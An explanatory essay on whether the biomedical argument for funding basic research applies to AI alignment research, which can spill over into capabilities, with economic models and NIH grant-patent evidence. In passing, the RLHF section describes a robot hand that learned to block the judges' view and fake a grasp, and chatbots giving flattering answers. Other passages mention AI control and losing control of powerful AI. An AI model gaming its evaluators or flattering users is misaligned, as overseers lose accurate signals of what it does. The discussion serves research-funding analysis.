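# Does the biomedical case for basic research hold for AI alignment, when alignment research can also make AI more capable?

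## The funding debate and the proposed difference between medicine and AI

Anyone who funds science has to decide how to divide the money between research aimed at understanding something and research aimed at a stated use. People have argued over this in medicine since the 1940s. One very influential position is that scientists should be fairly free to choose their topics, because nobody can tell in advance which study will lead to a cure.

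AI alignment research aims to make AI systems pursue what their developers or users intend, and to avoid harm when they do not. Its funders face the same choice as medical funders, and some have adopted the medical argument for basic research. But alignment research can also make AI systems more capable or speed up their development, and many of its funders consider that a drawback. In medicine, by contrast, a study of how cells divide rarely makes cancer more dangerous. The question is whether this difference is real, and whether it should change what alignment funders pay for.

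### Basic, applied and mission-oriented research

The standard definitions come from the *Frascati Manual 2015*, which the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) publishes so that countries can measure their research spending in the same way. It defines basic research as work that seeks new knowledge of the foundations of things, with no particular use in view. Applied research also seeks new knowledge, but toward a specific practical aim. The manual warns against treating these as steps in a fixed sequence, since product development can inform basic research and basic research can lead straight to a product. It also separates "pure" basic research, done only for the sake of knowledge, from "oriented" basic research, done because the knowledge is expected to help with a recognised problem. Nearly all basic research in alignment is oriented, since concern about AI motivates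 even its most abstract branches.

Mission-oriented funding is a different sort of category because it describes the funder, who names the problem and may then pay for basic or applied work on it. The American medical programme of the Second World War worked this way. In *Taking Stock*, a history of US biomedical funding, Sampat describes how the government's Committee on Medical Research set priorities with the military, coordinated research groups, and paid for everything from fundamental studies to manufacturing. The programme led to mass-produced penicillin, blood substitutes and malaria treatments.

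Vannevar Bush directed the wartime office to which this committee belonged, but he warned against using its methods in peacetime. In his report to President Truman, *Science—the Endless Frontier* (1945), he described basic research as "scientific capital" that all practical applications draw on. He thought it statistically certain that some fraction of basic studies would prove useful, but impossible to say which ones. He expected progress against heart disease and cancer to come from discoveries in unrelated subjects, perhaps unexpectedly. He therefore argued that the government should pay universities for basic research and let scientists follow their curiosity. Bush also made an economic argument, as Sampat notes, that industry would pay for applied research by itself but would spend too little on basic research.

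Bush's claim was narrower than people later took it to be. He held that discovery needs freedom, and that central support speeds up turning a discovery into a usable drug. Penicillin reached the troops in time, he wrote, because the government coordinated and supported its development. Senator Harley Kilgore, whose rival plan Bush was answering, wanted more planning from the top, attention to applied problems as well as basic ones, and more direct political accountability.

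In medicine Bush's approach mostly won. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which took over 46 leftover wartime contracts and became the world's largest public funder of research, let scientists propose projects and other scientists judge them. Cassius Van Slyke, who ran the new grants programme, wrote in 1946 that the side paths of an investigation often lead to more important findings than the main one. Bush had suggested that medical research could use perhaps $20 million a year. By 1965 the NIH budget was $959 million, and people kept asking what the money was for. During the War on Cancer in the early 1970s, the campaigner Mary Lasker and her allies were so frustrated by the NIH's inability to target a disease that they tried to split the National Cancer Institute off from it. Sampat's earlier paper, *Mission-oriented biomedical research at the NIH* (2012), lists the "serendipity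 hypothesis", the belief that medical advances come from unexpected directions, among the reasons the agency still kept its political support. Patent records provide some evidence for that belief.

The political scientist Donald Stokes thought the debate wrongly placed all research on a single line from basic to applied. In *Pasteur's Quadrant* (1997), he replaced that line with two separate questions: does the research seek fundamental understanding, and does a practical use inspire it? *RIP*, an article in Issues in Science and Technology, gives his three examples. The physicist Niels Bohr wanted understanding, the inventor Thomas Edison wanted a working device, and Louis Pasteur wanted both, and laid the foundations of microbiology while working on practical problems. Stokes called Pasteur's kind of work use-inspired basic research. If Stokes is right, a funder can insist on a practical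 problem without insisting on applied research, which removes much of the disagreement between Bush and Kilgore.

### Alignment research and its best-known technique

Alignment researchers start from a gap between what an AI system can do (its capability) and what it does in practice. For example, a chatbot may be able to give a correct answer but give a flattering one instead. Some researchers look for training methods that close the gap, while others look for ways to detect it or try to work out in theory when it will appear. Many of them worry most about rare and serious misbehaviour by future systems, especially when the system could expect to get away with it. A commenter in the online discussion *Alignment and capabilities* points out that if "capability" covers anything that makes an AI more useful to a customer, then alignment research is capabilities research by definition. If the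 word means only what a system can do, regardless of what anyone uses it for, we can still ask whether alignment research increases capability.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the technique at the centre of the dispute. Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023), in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, divide it into three steps. People first compare outputs: a chatbot produces two replies to the same message, and a person marks the better one. Developers then train a second model, the reward model, to predict these judgements, so that it gives high scores to the replies people would prefer. Finally they train the chatbot itself to score well. Developers often hold the chatbot back from drifting too far from the original model, by subtracting a penalty. In symbols, they then look for the version $p$ of the chatbot that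 maximises

$$J(p) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p}\,[R(x)] - \beta\, D(p, p_0)$$

where the first term is the average of the reward model's score $R(x)$ over the outputs $x$ that the chatbot produces, $D(p, p_0)$ measures how far it has moved from the original model $p_0$, and $\beta$ sets how much that distance counts.

RLHF is attractive because nobody has to write down what a good answer is. People only have to recognise one, which is usually easier than producing it. Relying on their judgement is also a weakness, because the training rewards whatever looks good to them. Casper and colleagues describe an experiment in which people judged flat images of a robotic hand that was supposed to grasp an object. The hand learned to move between the viewer and the object instead, because the judges could not distinguish this from grasping.

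### Where alignment work falls on the scale

RLHF is near the applied end, as is red-teaming, in which testers look for inputs that make a model misbehave. Interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a neural network, is in the middle, because some of it is meant to produce tools for catching bad behaviour and some is meant only to improve understanding. Learning theory and agent foundations are near the basic end. Learning theory is the mathematics of what a system can learn from a given amount of data, and agent foundations is the study of what it means for anything to have goals and make decisions.

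That ordering is rough, and people in the field disagree with parts of it. Two attempts to sort the work differ widely. In *Defining alignment research* (2024), the researcher Richard Ngo separates engineering, which aims to make things work, from science, which aims to understand them. He then divides the science by whether it studies a model's behaviour or its internal "cognition". *Why I funded PIBBSS* uses the older labels of basic and applied. In it, a donor who also works at the researcher-training programme MATS explains a $25,000 grant to PIBBSS, an organisation that supports exploratory alignment research.

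| Kind of work | Ngo | *Why I funded PIBBSS* |
|---|---|---|
| RLHF | engineering | not placed |
| Resistance to adversarial attacks | engineering | not placed |
| Scalable oversight (helping people supervise work they cannot easily check) | science of behaviour | applied |
| AI control (safeguards meant to hold even if a model works against them) | science of behaviour | applied |
| Interpretability | science of cognition | basic |
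| Agent foundations | science of cognition | basic |

The two agree about the bottom of the table but disagree about oversight and control. Ngo calls the exact placement "inherently subjective" and admits putting adversarial robustness under engineering mainly because the best fixes so far are hacky, even though scientists have studied the attacks rigorously. RLHF is also hard to classify, since Casper and colleagues treat it both as a basic technique for studying alignment and as a practical tool for products.

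In the comments on Ngo's post, Ngo and a reader disagreed about whether the researcher's purpose should count. The reader proposed that alignment research is whatever people do with the main goal of making AI aligned. By that definition, someone who studies neural networks out of curiosity is doing "basic science", not alignment research. Ngo objected that grants would then go to people who express the right motives, and that the great breakthroughs have tended to come from people fascinated by the subject itself. The reader replied that funders should judge whether a proposal looks useful for alignment, whatever its author intends. But usefulness is also disputed: Ngo thought the interpretability researcher Chris Olah had done more than almost anyone to benefit alignment, while a commenter called the same work approximately irrelevant to it. A funder who wants to support "basic alignment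 research" has to decide whether purpose counts and how to judge relevance before making grants.

### The borrowed argument

Set out in steps, the case that alignment funders borrow from medicine runs like this:

1. Basic biomedical research pays off in ways that nobody can predict when the grant is made.
2. Funders of biomedical research should therefore not steer it hard toward applications.
3. Alignment research resembles biomedical research in this respect.
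4. Funders of alignment research should therefore not steer it hard toward applications either.

People do reason this way, though seldom so explicitly. The PIBBSS donor wanted a place for "weird ideas" that was modelled on the best basic science institutions. The donor also thought the main funders of technical AI safety had shifted toward applied work. Ngo appeals to Darwin, whose study of barnacles and finches led to principles that govern all life. He expects big advances in understanding neural networks to be useful in many ways.

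One can doubt the comparison with medicine for reasons other than danger. Nora Ammann, a co-founder of PIBBSS, responded to the donor's explanation by describing theoretical projects that seemed compelling but came to nothing, because the theorists never had experimental results by which to judge their progress. In another reply, Adam Scholl questioned whether Darwin, Carnot or Shannon had depended much on quick feedback from the systems of their day. PIBBSS's research director answered that Carnot and Shannon had surely gained from contact with the industry around them. This repeats the disagreement between Bush and Kilgore on a smaller scale, and either side could be right without undermining the comparison with medicine.

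The objection that does threaten the comparison is that unpredictable results alone don't justify a hands-off funder. A funder should welcome surprises only if they are good on balance, and in medicine that assumption is so natural that hardly anyone states it. In Bush's chapter on disease, unexpected discoveries always help the patient. (Elsewhere in the report, Bush mentioned that many leaders of radar development had been studying the atomic nucleus before the war, and he counted military uses as a further return on basic science.) Medical research can produce harmful findings, most obviously when it makes pathogens more dangerous, but the standard argument treats these as exceptions.

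In AI, the unexpected result of basic research may well be a more powerful system that nobody yet knows how to control. Ngo's remark about neural networks also applies to this risk, because an insight that is useful in many ways is useful to people building more capable models too. The more often basic research produces useful surprises, as the serendipity argument predicts, the more it will also advance capabilities. *Safety and General Capabilities*, a chapter page from the textbook AI Safety Book, calls such effects "capabilities externalities" and tells researchers to aim for differential progress, which means advancing safety faster than the capabilities that create the danger. When safety research increases capabilities or speeds up AI development, the effect is more commonly called capabilities spillover.

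### How spillover happens

There are at least three routes, and they call for different evidence.

An alignment technique can directly make models better at tasks. Ngo says that RLHF makes language models more obedient and more capable of carrying out tasks coherently. Scalable oversight could have a similar effect by improving training data. Ngo cites a study in which AI critics found hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data that people had rated flawless. A company can use such a critic to catch misbehaviour or to train a stronger model. This route to greater capability is the easiest to check, since researchers can test a model before and after applying the technique.

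A technique can also draw investment into AI by making products sell, even if it doesn't raise a model's score on any test of ability. A model that follows instructions and doesn't insult customers is worth more than an equally able one that lacks those traits, and the revenue pays for bigger models later. *From AGI to ASI* (2026), a report on possible paths to superhuman AI, makes the related point that alignment difficulties may hold back capability development itself, because nobody can make good use of an uncontrollable system for automated research or in products. If so, every alignment success makes capability development easier. But people still dispute how much RLHF sped it up, because companies want obedient products anyway and might have found another way to get them.

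The remaining way alignment research can advance capabilities is through its ideas. A researcher publishes an explanation of why a network behaves as it does, and a reader uses it to design a better one. According to Ngo, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an early centre of agent foundations work, thought its theory might advance capabilities in this way and therefore kept some of the theory secret. This kind of spillover is very hard to measure because the gain may come years later, in a system whose designers cite no sources.

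Misuse is a separate problem from capability gains, although both are often discussed as dual use. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) argues that techniques for finely controlling a model's behaviour may help malicious people use it to cause catastrophes, and asks that alignment papers include a short assessment of this risk. *Position* (2026) warns that censors could use alignment methods. In both cases the harm comes from the people directing the model, and can occur even if the model becomes no more capable. Neither paper concludes that alignment research should stop.

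Both basic and applied alignment research can spill over into capabilities, which complicates a funder's choice between them. RLHF is applied, and people worry mostly that it improves models and sells products. Agent foundations is basic research with little to offer a product team this year, but people worry that someone will eventually build something with its ideas. Moving money from RLHF to agent foundations would exchange a fairly visible risk for one that is slower and harder to see, and a funder can't learn from the medical debate which risk is larger.

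## Theory: how harmful spillover changes a funder's calculation

Around 1960 economists worked out why industry spends too little on basic research, as Bush had said it would. Their explanation also depends on spillover, but the beneficial kind. A firm that pays for a study gets only part of the benefit, because others use the results for free.

### Why firms do too little basic research

Arrow (1962), in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention*, treats research as the production of information, which is hard to sell. Information may be expensive to produce but costs almost nothing to copy, so the first buyer can become a rival seller. Buyers also can't judge what information is worth before seeing it, and once they have seen it, they have it for free. Patents solve only part of the problem. Arrow imagines a researcher who discovers, after long tests, that some metal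 resists high heat. A patent might make users of that metal pay. But the discovery will also lead other inventors to test chemically related metals, and no workable law could charge all of them for using it.

Firms underinvest most in basic research, because its results are used mainly in further research. Basic research is also risky, and firms can't insure against failure as they would against fire, because the insurance would give them less reason to succeed. Arrow concluded that governments, or other bodies that don't have to make a profit, would need to pay for research. Once the results exist, they should be free to everyone, because an extra user costs nothing.

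Richard Nelson had made a similar case in 1959. Both economists argued that firms pay for less exploratory research than society would want. Firms do pay for some, partly to follow the field and partly to understand what their rivals are doing, as the National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999), a history of government support for computing, points out. Terence Kealey's *The Economic Laws of Scientific Research* (1996) disputes the case for public funding and holds that science would do better with no government support at all. *A Science Funding Contrarian*, a review of the book in Issues in Science and Technology, argues that Kealey read history selectively.

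Nelson later found the argument lopsided. In *Reflections on “The Simple Economics of Basic Scientific Research”*, Nelson (2006) objects to explaining universities purely by what markets do badly, with no account of how scientists work together. He also gives up his old assumption that basic researchers take little interest in practical uses. He notes that most modern research is in fields with a practical purpose, such as cancer research and computer science. Stokes put Pasteur's work in the same category. But Nelson stands by his view that society loses when someone patents a basic scientific finding and shuts other researchers out.

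### What changes when the spillover does harm

Arrow's paper mentions a gap between private and social "benefit (or cost)", so the theory has always covered harms as well as benefits. The argument for funding basic research is based only on the benefits.

Part of that argument still holds when the spillover is harmful. A dangerous finding is as easy to copy as a useful one, and as hard to keep secret. Firms still dislike long and risky research. But the conclusion about how much research they will do changes, because a firm has little reason to care about effects on outsiders, good or bad. It does too little research if outsiders gain and too much if they lose.

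AI companies probably spend too much on capability and too little on preventing catastrophes. This follows if developers capture much of the value of their systems but bear a smaller share of any catastrophe, as Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2023) suggest they may in *Safeguarding the safeguards*, a paper on how governments and foundations should support alignment. The paper doesn't try to measure either share. When a project contributes both to capability and to preventing catastrophes, the theory can't show whether companies spend too much or too little on it without an estimate of how much it contributes to each.

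Companies can also overspend on research that isn't dangerous. The National Research Council describes racing, where a firm pays heavily to launch a product six months before its competitors, although customers gain little from having it sooner. The council judged that this waste does not overturn the general finding that markets produce too little knowledge. But in AI the extra speed may itself be harmful, which would be a much stronger objection than waste.

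Harmful spillover reverses the recommendation to distribute research freely. Arrow reasoned that people should get information for whatever it costs to pass it on, which is usually close to nothing. If one more reader might build something dangerous, the price would have to reflect that danger too, and perhaps some people shouldn't get the information at any price. Nelson defends open science by arguing that rapid progress takes many minds with competing ideas. For a funder who worries that capabilities are advancing too fast, that is a reason to keep some results private.

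Arrow's advice about variety mostly holds up. Early in a field nobody knows which line of research is best, so a funder should support many and drop the weaker ones as evidence comes in. But this works best when researchers on each project can see the results of all the others. A funder who restricts the sharing of dangerous findings will be slower to learn which lines to drop.

### A worked example

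A simple model shows how much depends on the size of the harm. It is only an illustration, with invented numbers. Let a project's value be

$$V = b - r\,d$$

where $b$ is its direct benefit to safety, $d$ is the number of days by which it brings dangerous AI closer, and $r$ is the safety progress lost for each of those days. To give the numbers a meaning, measure $b$ in ordinary days of work by the whole safety field. A project with $b = 12$ then advances safety as much as everyone in the field normally does in twelve days, and $r = 1$ means that each day of speed-up costs one such day.

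Suppose a funder can afford either an applied project or a basic one. The applied project has the larger direct benefit, but it also improves products, which speeds up AI by five days. The basic project speeds up AI by one day if its insight interests only safety researchers, and by seven days if it spreads to people who build more capable models.

| Project | $b$ | $d$ | $V$ at $r=0$ | $V$ at $r=0.5$ | $V$ at $r=1$ | $V$ at $r=2$ |
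|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applied | 12 | 5 | 12 | 9.5 | 7 | 2 |
| Basic, insight stays in the field | 9 | 1 | 9 | 8.5 | 8 | 7 |
| Basic, insight spreads | 9 | 7 | 9 | 5.5 | 2 | −5 |

If spillover does no harm, as the medical case assumes, $d$ is zero for both projects and the applied one wins by 12 to 9. At $r = 1$, the basic project wins by 8 to 7 if its insight stays in the field. The ranking flips at $r = 0.75$, where $12 - 5r = 9 - r$. If the insight spreads, the applied project wins by 7 to 2 at $r = 1$, and it wins at any other positive $r$ too. So a funder has to know how much harm each project does, because the existence of harmful spillover alone is no reason to prefer basic or applied work.

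That is hard to know when choosing a basic project, because nobody can predict whether its insight will spread. Let $q$ be the probability that it does. At $r = 1$ the basic project's expected value is $8 - 6q$, so the applied project is the better choice when $q$ is above one in six. Here the unpredictability of basic research, which Bush offered as a reason to fund it, counts against funding it.

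This slightly understates the case for basic research, since an insight that spreads may also help safety. Suppose the spread would add $s$ days of safety progress. It would also add six days of speed-up, so it does more good than harm only if $s$ is greater than $6r$.

The value of $r$ is also uncertain. Guest and colleagues mention the view that work on catastrophic risks will become easier later, when researchers have more capable systems to study and can use AI to help. If so, losing a day now means losing less than a full day of progress, as long as researchers still get the same amount of time with the later systems. If the speed-up shortens that later period instead, each lost day could mean losing much more than a day of progress.

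A funder can also easily overstate $b$. In *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, a guide to judging AI research by its effect on extreme risks, Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022) point out that more capable models often score better on safety tests too. A researcher can therefore raise a safety score just by making the model more capable. Hendrycks and Mazeika argue that safety research should improve safety by more than would have happened by default, and only that extra improvement belongs in $b$.

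Their remedy is to aim for a better ratio of safety to capability. Guest and colleagues similarly want public funders to favour the highest ratio of risk reduction to usefulness. Choosing projects by ratio can give a different answer from the formula. The applied project yields 2.4 days of safety progress per day of speed-up, and the basic project whose insight stays in the field yields 9. Ranking by ratio would put the basic project first even at $r = 0.5$, where the applied one is worth more. Ratios make sense for a funder who wants the most safety within a limit on total speed-up. If money is the limit, they can mislead, since a trivial project with no spillover has an infinite ratio.

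A deeper objection to calculations like these is Nelson's later view that economists, himself included, had treated the uncertainty of research too neatly. In many real cases, the people involved never imagined what would happen, so they could hardly have given it a probability. A funder who chooses a value of $q$ for an insight nobody has had yet is largely guessing, though the model can still show which guesses matter.

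### Rare disasters

Multiplying days by a rate suits harm that builds up gradually. Pathogen research follows a different pattern, in which almost every project does no harm and one might start a pandemic. A better formula for it is

$$V = b - p\,L$$

where $p$ is the probability that the project causes a disaster and $L$ is the loss if it does.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that $b = 9$ and $L = 1{,}000{,}000$. If $p$ is one in a million, the expected loss is 1 and the project is worth 8. If $p$ is one in a hundred thousand, the expected loss is 10 and the project is worth −1. A tenfold error in estimating $p$ can therefore lead a funder to mistake a bad project for a good one. The funder is unlikely to discover the error from experience, because at either rate it could support a thousand such projects and probably never see a disaster.

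Safety engineers count this sort of improvement in "nines". Hendrycks and Mazeika explain that a system that works 99% of the time has two nines of reliability, one that works 99.9% of the time has three, and each further nine cuts the chance of failure tenfold. In the pathogen example, one more nine takes the expected loss from 10 to 1, a reduction equal to the whole benefit of the research. Containment can provide that extra nine. Hendrycks and Mazeika treat risk as a product of a hazard's severity, people's exposure to it and their vulnerability, and a sealed laboratory reduces exposure without changing what the scientists learn.

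An idea about how to train neural networks is harder to contain, because it spreads whenever somebody reads about it. The same is true of a published recipe for a deadlier virus, which a sealed laboratory can't contain. Some AI research might also fit the rare-disaster formula better than the gradual one, because a single insight could make possible a dangerous system that nobody would otherwise have built for years. Hendrycks and Mazeika add that if people lose control of a powerful AI, they may have no ability to cope. In that case, $L$ is so large that the expected loss outweighs any ordinary benefit even when $p$ is small.

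The two formulas support different policies. If harm is gradual, a funder should mark down every project according to its speed-up. If harm is rare and enormous, it makes more sense to treat a few projects very strictly and leave the others alone. The second policy suits medicine only if the dangerous projects are few and recognisable, which has to be checked by counting them.

### Who profits from the hazard

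If AI research has a steady harmful spillover and medicine has only an occasional one, the most likely reason is that companies can profit from the spillover in AI. When a biologist learns how a virus could spread faster, almost no company can profit from the discovery, and the companies best able to use biological findings earn their money by treating disease. An AI developer builds the system that may become dangerous and earns more as that system becomes more capable. When alignment research turns up a way to improve models, companies with engineers, computers and investors are ready to use it.

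Competition among AI developers makes it more likely that somebody will use a finding, but it also limits the damage by making each finding less decisive. Guest and colleagues think it would be surprising if stray insights from alignment had a major effect on capabilities, given how many people already work on capabilities deliberately. A company that could pick up an idea quickly might soon have found it anyway, so $d$ should count only the time between when the company picks up the idea and when it would have found it independently.

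State weapons programmes are a counterexample to the claim that nobody gains from a worse disease. The Soviet Union secretly ran a large biological weapons programme for years after signing the 1972 treaty that bans such weapons. Private groups have also tried to use disease as a weapon. *ASI existential risk* (Nielsen, 2025), an essay that questions alignment as a goal, describes the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, whose leaders set out in the 1990s to bring about the apocalypse they had predicted. The cult had more than 10,000 recruits, some with scientific training, and its attempts to use chemical and biological weapons killed dozens of people.

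So dangerous biology has buyers, but they don't form a market like the one for AI. A weapons programme costs money and has to hide its results. It can't use sales revenue to develop deadlier strains, the way an AI company can use subscription revenue to develop more capable models.

Without such a market, dangerous biology may also be easier to give up. Nielsen gives the example of mirror bacteria, hypothetical organisms whose molecules are all mirror images of the normal ones. Immune systems might fail to recognise them. Scientists driven by curiosity were working toward some of the basic elements until many of them published a warning in the journal *Science* and abandoned the work. They did not have to persuade a large industry to stop too. Still, this was pure basic research, and it was heading toward organisms that some scientists believe could cause mass extinctions.

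Antibiotic resistance looks more like the AI case, because ordinary commerce drives it. A drug company earns money on every dose, and each dose gives resistant bacteria an advantage, which harms other patients. A company with a newer antibiotic may even profit when an old one stops working. But resistance is a by-product that ruins the original maker's own drug, whereas AI customers pay for capability. The harm also comes from using antibiotics rather than researching them, and more research is part of the remedy. Biomedicine and AI therefore differ in degree, but the difference is large, because AI sales directly fund the next and possibly more dangerous system.

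Developers' incentives can also make successful safety research harmful in a way that the formula $V = b - rd$ leaves out. In what Guest and colleagues call the "dangerous valley", research makes a system safe enough for its developer to release, but not safe enough for everyone else. Suppose release would earn the developer 10 and benefit society by 20, while a catastrophe would cost society 1,000, of which the developer would bear 100. The developer will release the system if the chance of catastrophe is below 10%, but society benefits on average only if it is below 2%. If alignment research brings the chance down from 15% to 5%, the developer releases a system it would otherwise have held back, and society is worse off by 30 on average. Further research that brought the chance down to 1% would make release worthwhile for society too. A regulator could also prevent the loss by blocking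 release at 5%.

### Choosing what to speed up

One general answer to mixed effects like these is differential technological development, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom named in *Existential Risks* (2002). It means slowing down dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that protect against dangers posed by other technologies. In biology, Bostrom wanted more research on vaccines, drugs, sensors and protective gear, and as much delay as possible for biological weapons. He called work that helps attackers and defenders equally "neutral" for security, except when done by countries one considers responsible.

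The introductory summary *Differential technological development* discusses the worry that this is futile because people will eventually build whatever is feasible. Bostrom accepted much of that. He thought people probably could not stop a technology with large commercial potential, since some would evade a ban, but that they could still affect how fast technologies arrive and in what order. Nielsen is less pessimistic about bans, arguing that commercial potential is not inherent in a technology and that public opinion, among other things, can change it.

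The formula $V = b - rd$ applies a version of Bostrom's principle to a single project. It counts a project as differential progress when the safety it adds is greater than the safety lost to its speed-up. But Bostrom's essay shows that people can disagree about whether $r$ is positive. He wanted superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, to come early. He reasoned that humanity would have to face its dangers at some point anyway, and that superintelligence could help with other dangers, such as self-replicating nanotechnology. If those gains outweigh the lost safety work, $r$ is negative and speed-up counts in a project's favour. At $r = -0.5$, the applied project in the example is worth 14.5, and the basic one is worth 9.5 if its insight stays in the field and 12.5 if it spreads.

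In a 2025 essay, Nielsen takes nearly the opposite view. He thinks the main danger of superintelligence is the power it would give people to discover and build destructive technologies, even if the AI never rebels. On this view, making one system well behaved achieves little, because somebody else can build or modify another. He cites the biologist Kevin Esvelt, who found that a few hundred dollars of extra training made an openly available model far more helpful for producing pandemic agents. If Nielsen is right, much alignment work has a small $b$ and a large $d$, whether it is basic or applied.

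Even people who agree about $r$ need some foresight to apply the principle. A preprint on differential technology development says that someone must be able to anticipate or identify a technology's effects, and someone must be able to change its timing. It concludes that both are sometimes possible, even after a harmful technology has begun to spread. But the argument for basic research starts from the claim that nobody can predict where such research will lead. A funder can't fully believe both things about the same project, because if its uses are unpredictable, nobody knows that it will help safety more than capability. A funder who can tell that it will doesn't need the argument from unpredictability to justify the project.

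A funder can partly avoid this problem by waiting for the result and then deciding who should see it. Guest and colleagues suggest that researchers might share some dual-use findings only with people who work on safeguards, though they think this will often be the wrong approach because it makes the findings harder to check and build on. In the example, suppose that restricted sharing cuts the basic project's benefit from 9 to 6 and its speed-up from seven days to one. At $r = 1$, the project's value rises from 2 to 5. If the insight was never going to spread, the same restriction would lower the benefit by 3 without preventing any speed-up.

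### What a grant adds

The value of a project isn't the same as the value of paying for it. If a company would have done the work anyway, a grant achieves little. Funders call the difference that their money makes its additionality. Let $a$ be the share of a project that would not happen without the grant. The grant is then worth

$$a\,(b - r\,d)$$

Suppose $a$ is 0.25 for the applied project, because a company would probably pay for it, and 1 for the basic project, because nobody else would. With no harmful spillover, the applied grant is worth 3 and the basic grant 9. At $r = 1$, they are worth 1.75 and 8. Even if the basic insight spreads and causes seven days of speed-up, the basic grant is still worth slightly more, at 2 compared with 1.75. In this example, additionality matters more than spillover. Additionality is also the part of the Nelson-Arrow argument that still holds when spillover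 can do harm, so a public funder should look for good work that firms have no reason to pay for.

Firms have good reason to pay for some alignment work, because obedient models sell better. *Six Thoughts on AI Safety* describes safety and alignment as AI capabilities that become more important as people use AI where more is at stake. Nielsen calls alignment a form of "market-supplied safety". Guest and colleagues mention that developers have used RLHF both to make models better at summarising text and to make them refuse harmful requests. A grant to improve summarising would largely pay for something a company wanted anyway.

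Companies have weaker reasons to work on preventing rare catastrophes. Guest and colleagues argue that competition puts any developer that spends heavily on safety at a disadvantage, and that the results are hard to see. Users quickly report whether a chatbot has become more helpful, but nobody can easily observe that a disaster has become less likely. Guest and colleagues suggest candidates for public money, including methods for detecting unusual behaviour in AI systems and "model organisms" of misalignment, models that researchers train to misbehave so they can study the failure.

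Some of this work is applied. A method for detecting unusual behaviour is a practical tool, but it may have as little commercial support as abstract theory if it guards against something that customers never see. Basic AI research, in turn, isn't always neglected. Nelson argued in 1959 that a firm with a wide range of products has more reason to pay for basic research, because it can use more of the unexpected results. A company that sells one general-purpose model for everything from programming to translation is an extreme case, since it can use almost any advance in understanding how models work. A funder who wants additionality should therefore ask whether a company would pay for the particular project, which is only loosely related to whether the project is basic or applied.

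Low additionality also reduces harm. If a company would have developed a technique just as soon without the grant, then funding it didn't speed up AI, and the funder deserves little blame or credit. The calculation is harder when the company would have done only part of the work. It might have made the model more helpful but skipped the tests for dangerous behaviour, in which case the grant adds mostly safety. The grant might also pay for work already in the company's budget, which would free that money for a larger model.

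The best choice of projects also depends on the size of the funder's budget. Guest and colleagues note that a funder who starts with the projects that reduce the most risk for the least added usefulness will eventually run out of them. A small foundation may be able to avoid commercially useful alignment work, while a government with a large budget may find that some of it is the best remaining option.

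## Grant and patent records: how basic and applied biomedical research compare

Medical funders can check the case for basic research against decades of grant and patent records. Scientists name their NIH grants in their papers, and companies cite those papers in their patents, so economists can trace drugs back to grants. This method would probably work less well for AI. Sampat thinks patents and citations are a better guide to innovation in the life sciences than in other fields.

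### How often companies use basic and applied research

In *The applied value of public investments in biomedical research*, Li, Azoulay and Sampat (2017) traced 365,380 grants, nearly all those the NIH awarded between 1980 and 2007. About 8% led directly to a patent, usually one held by the scientists' university or hospital, while about 31% produced a paper that a company later cited in a patent. Fewer than 1% of grants led directly to a patent on a marketed drug, while 5% produced a paper cited in such a patent.

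Most of the practical effect therefore came through papers that anyone could read. A medical funder that kept its results private, as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute did with some of its alignment theory, would prevent many of these uses.

The economists sorted the grants into basic and applied research in four ways, because people disagree about how to classify them. Three of the methods used software to match each grant's abstract to the standard keywords for medical papers. The fourth used NIH records to identify which grants were made in response to a call for proposals on a chosen topic.

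| What made a grant "applied" | Share of grants | How often company patents cited the research |
|---|---|---|
| It concerned a disease | 50% | 35%, against 30% for other grants |
| It concerned patients or other human subjects | 49% | Virtually the same as for other grants |
| It answered an NIH call for proposals | 24% | Similar to other grants |
| It studied a complex animal instead of a simple organism (non-disease grants only) | not comparable | Slightly more often than for simple organisms |

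The largest difference Li and colleagues report is five percentage points. They conclude that basic research is nearly as productive as applied research, and find little evidence that it is much more productive. They suggest that the distinction between basic and applied research may not be very useful for deciding what to fund.

The two kinds of grant differed more in timing. Grants that didn't involve patients kept gaining links to drug patents after the patient-oriented ones had levelled off. A funder who judged both after a few years would undervalue the basic work. But an alignment funder who expects dangerous AI soon has some reason to discount benefits that arrive late.

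The near tie could also be partly due to crude sorting. A study of how a virus enters a cell counts as applied because it concerns a disease, though Stokes would have called it use-inspired basic research. Mixing the two groups this way tends to make them look more alike than they are. The citation count is also imperfect. Companies cite papers for legal reasons, sometimes without having learned much from them, and the count misses ideas that reach a company through a newly hired scientist or a chain of other papers.

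### What an extra $10 million causes

These percentages don't show that the grants caused the patents. After a new cancer drug succeeds, both the NIH and drug companies may put money into the science behind it. Patents would then follow NIH funding even if the funding had achieved nothing. Azoulay, Graff Zivin and colleagues (2019), in *Public R&D Investments and Private-sector Patenting*, avoided this problem by using a quirk in how the NIH ranks applications. Their method works like this:

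1. They divide NIH research into small areas, each combining a disease, a scientific topic and a year, such as cancer and cell signalling in 1995. Their 153,076 grants fall into 14,085 of these areas.
2. They look at how applications compete. One committee scores and ranks all the applications on cell signalling, whatever the disease. The National Cancer Institute then takes the cancer applications from every committee and funds them in order of those ranks until its money runs out. A cancer application can therefore lose because its committee happened to receive strong applications about other diseases.
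3. They take the 25 applications just above each institute's cut-off and the 25 just below it. Luck largely decides which of these get money, so a research area should win about half of its applications in this group.
4. They subtract the money an area could expect from this group from the money it got. The difference is the area's "windfall", which can be negative.
5. They check whether areas with larger windfalls later had more patents, comparing areas that had the same number of applications near the cut-off and similar scores.

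The economists illustrate the fourth step with a simplified cancer institute and a group of ten applications for $2 million each. Five are about cell signalling and five about tumour physiology, and the two sets have the same average scores and ranks. Each topic's expected funding is $5 million, half of what its applications request. The institute actually funds two cell signalling applications and three tumour physiology applications. Cell signalling therefore gets $4 million, a windfall of −$1 million, and tumour physiology gets $6 million, a windfall of +$1 million.

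The windfall makes up only part of an area's funding, so the economists have to scale the result:

$$\text{effect of funding} = \frac{\text{extra patents per dollar of windfall}}{\text{extra total funding per dollar of windfall}}$$

The denominator is about 1.1, so each dollar an area wins by luck near the cut-off raises its total funding by about $1.10. The numerator covers all company patents that cite research similar to the NIH-funded work, even if they don't cite the NIH-funded papers themselves. This broader count addresses the worry that public money only replaces private money, because in that case the total number of patents would not rise.

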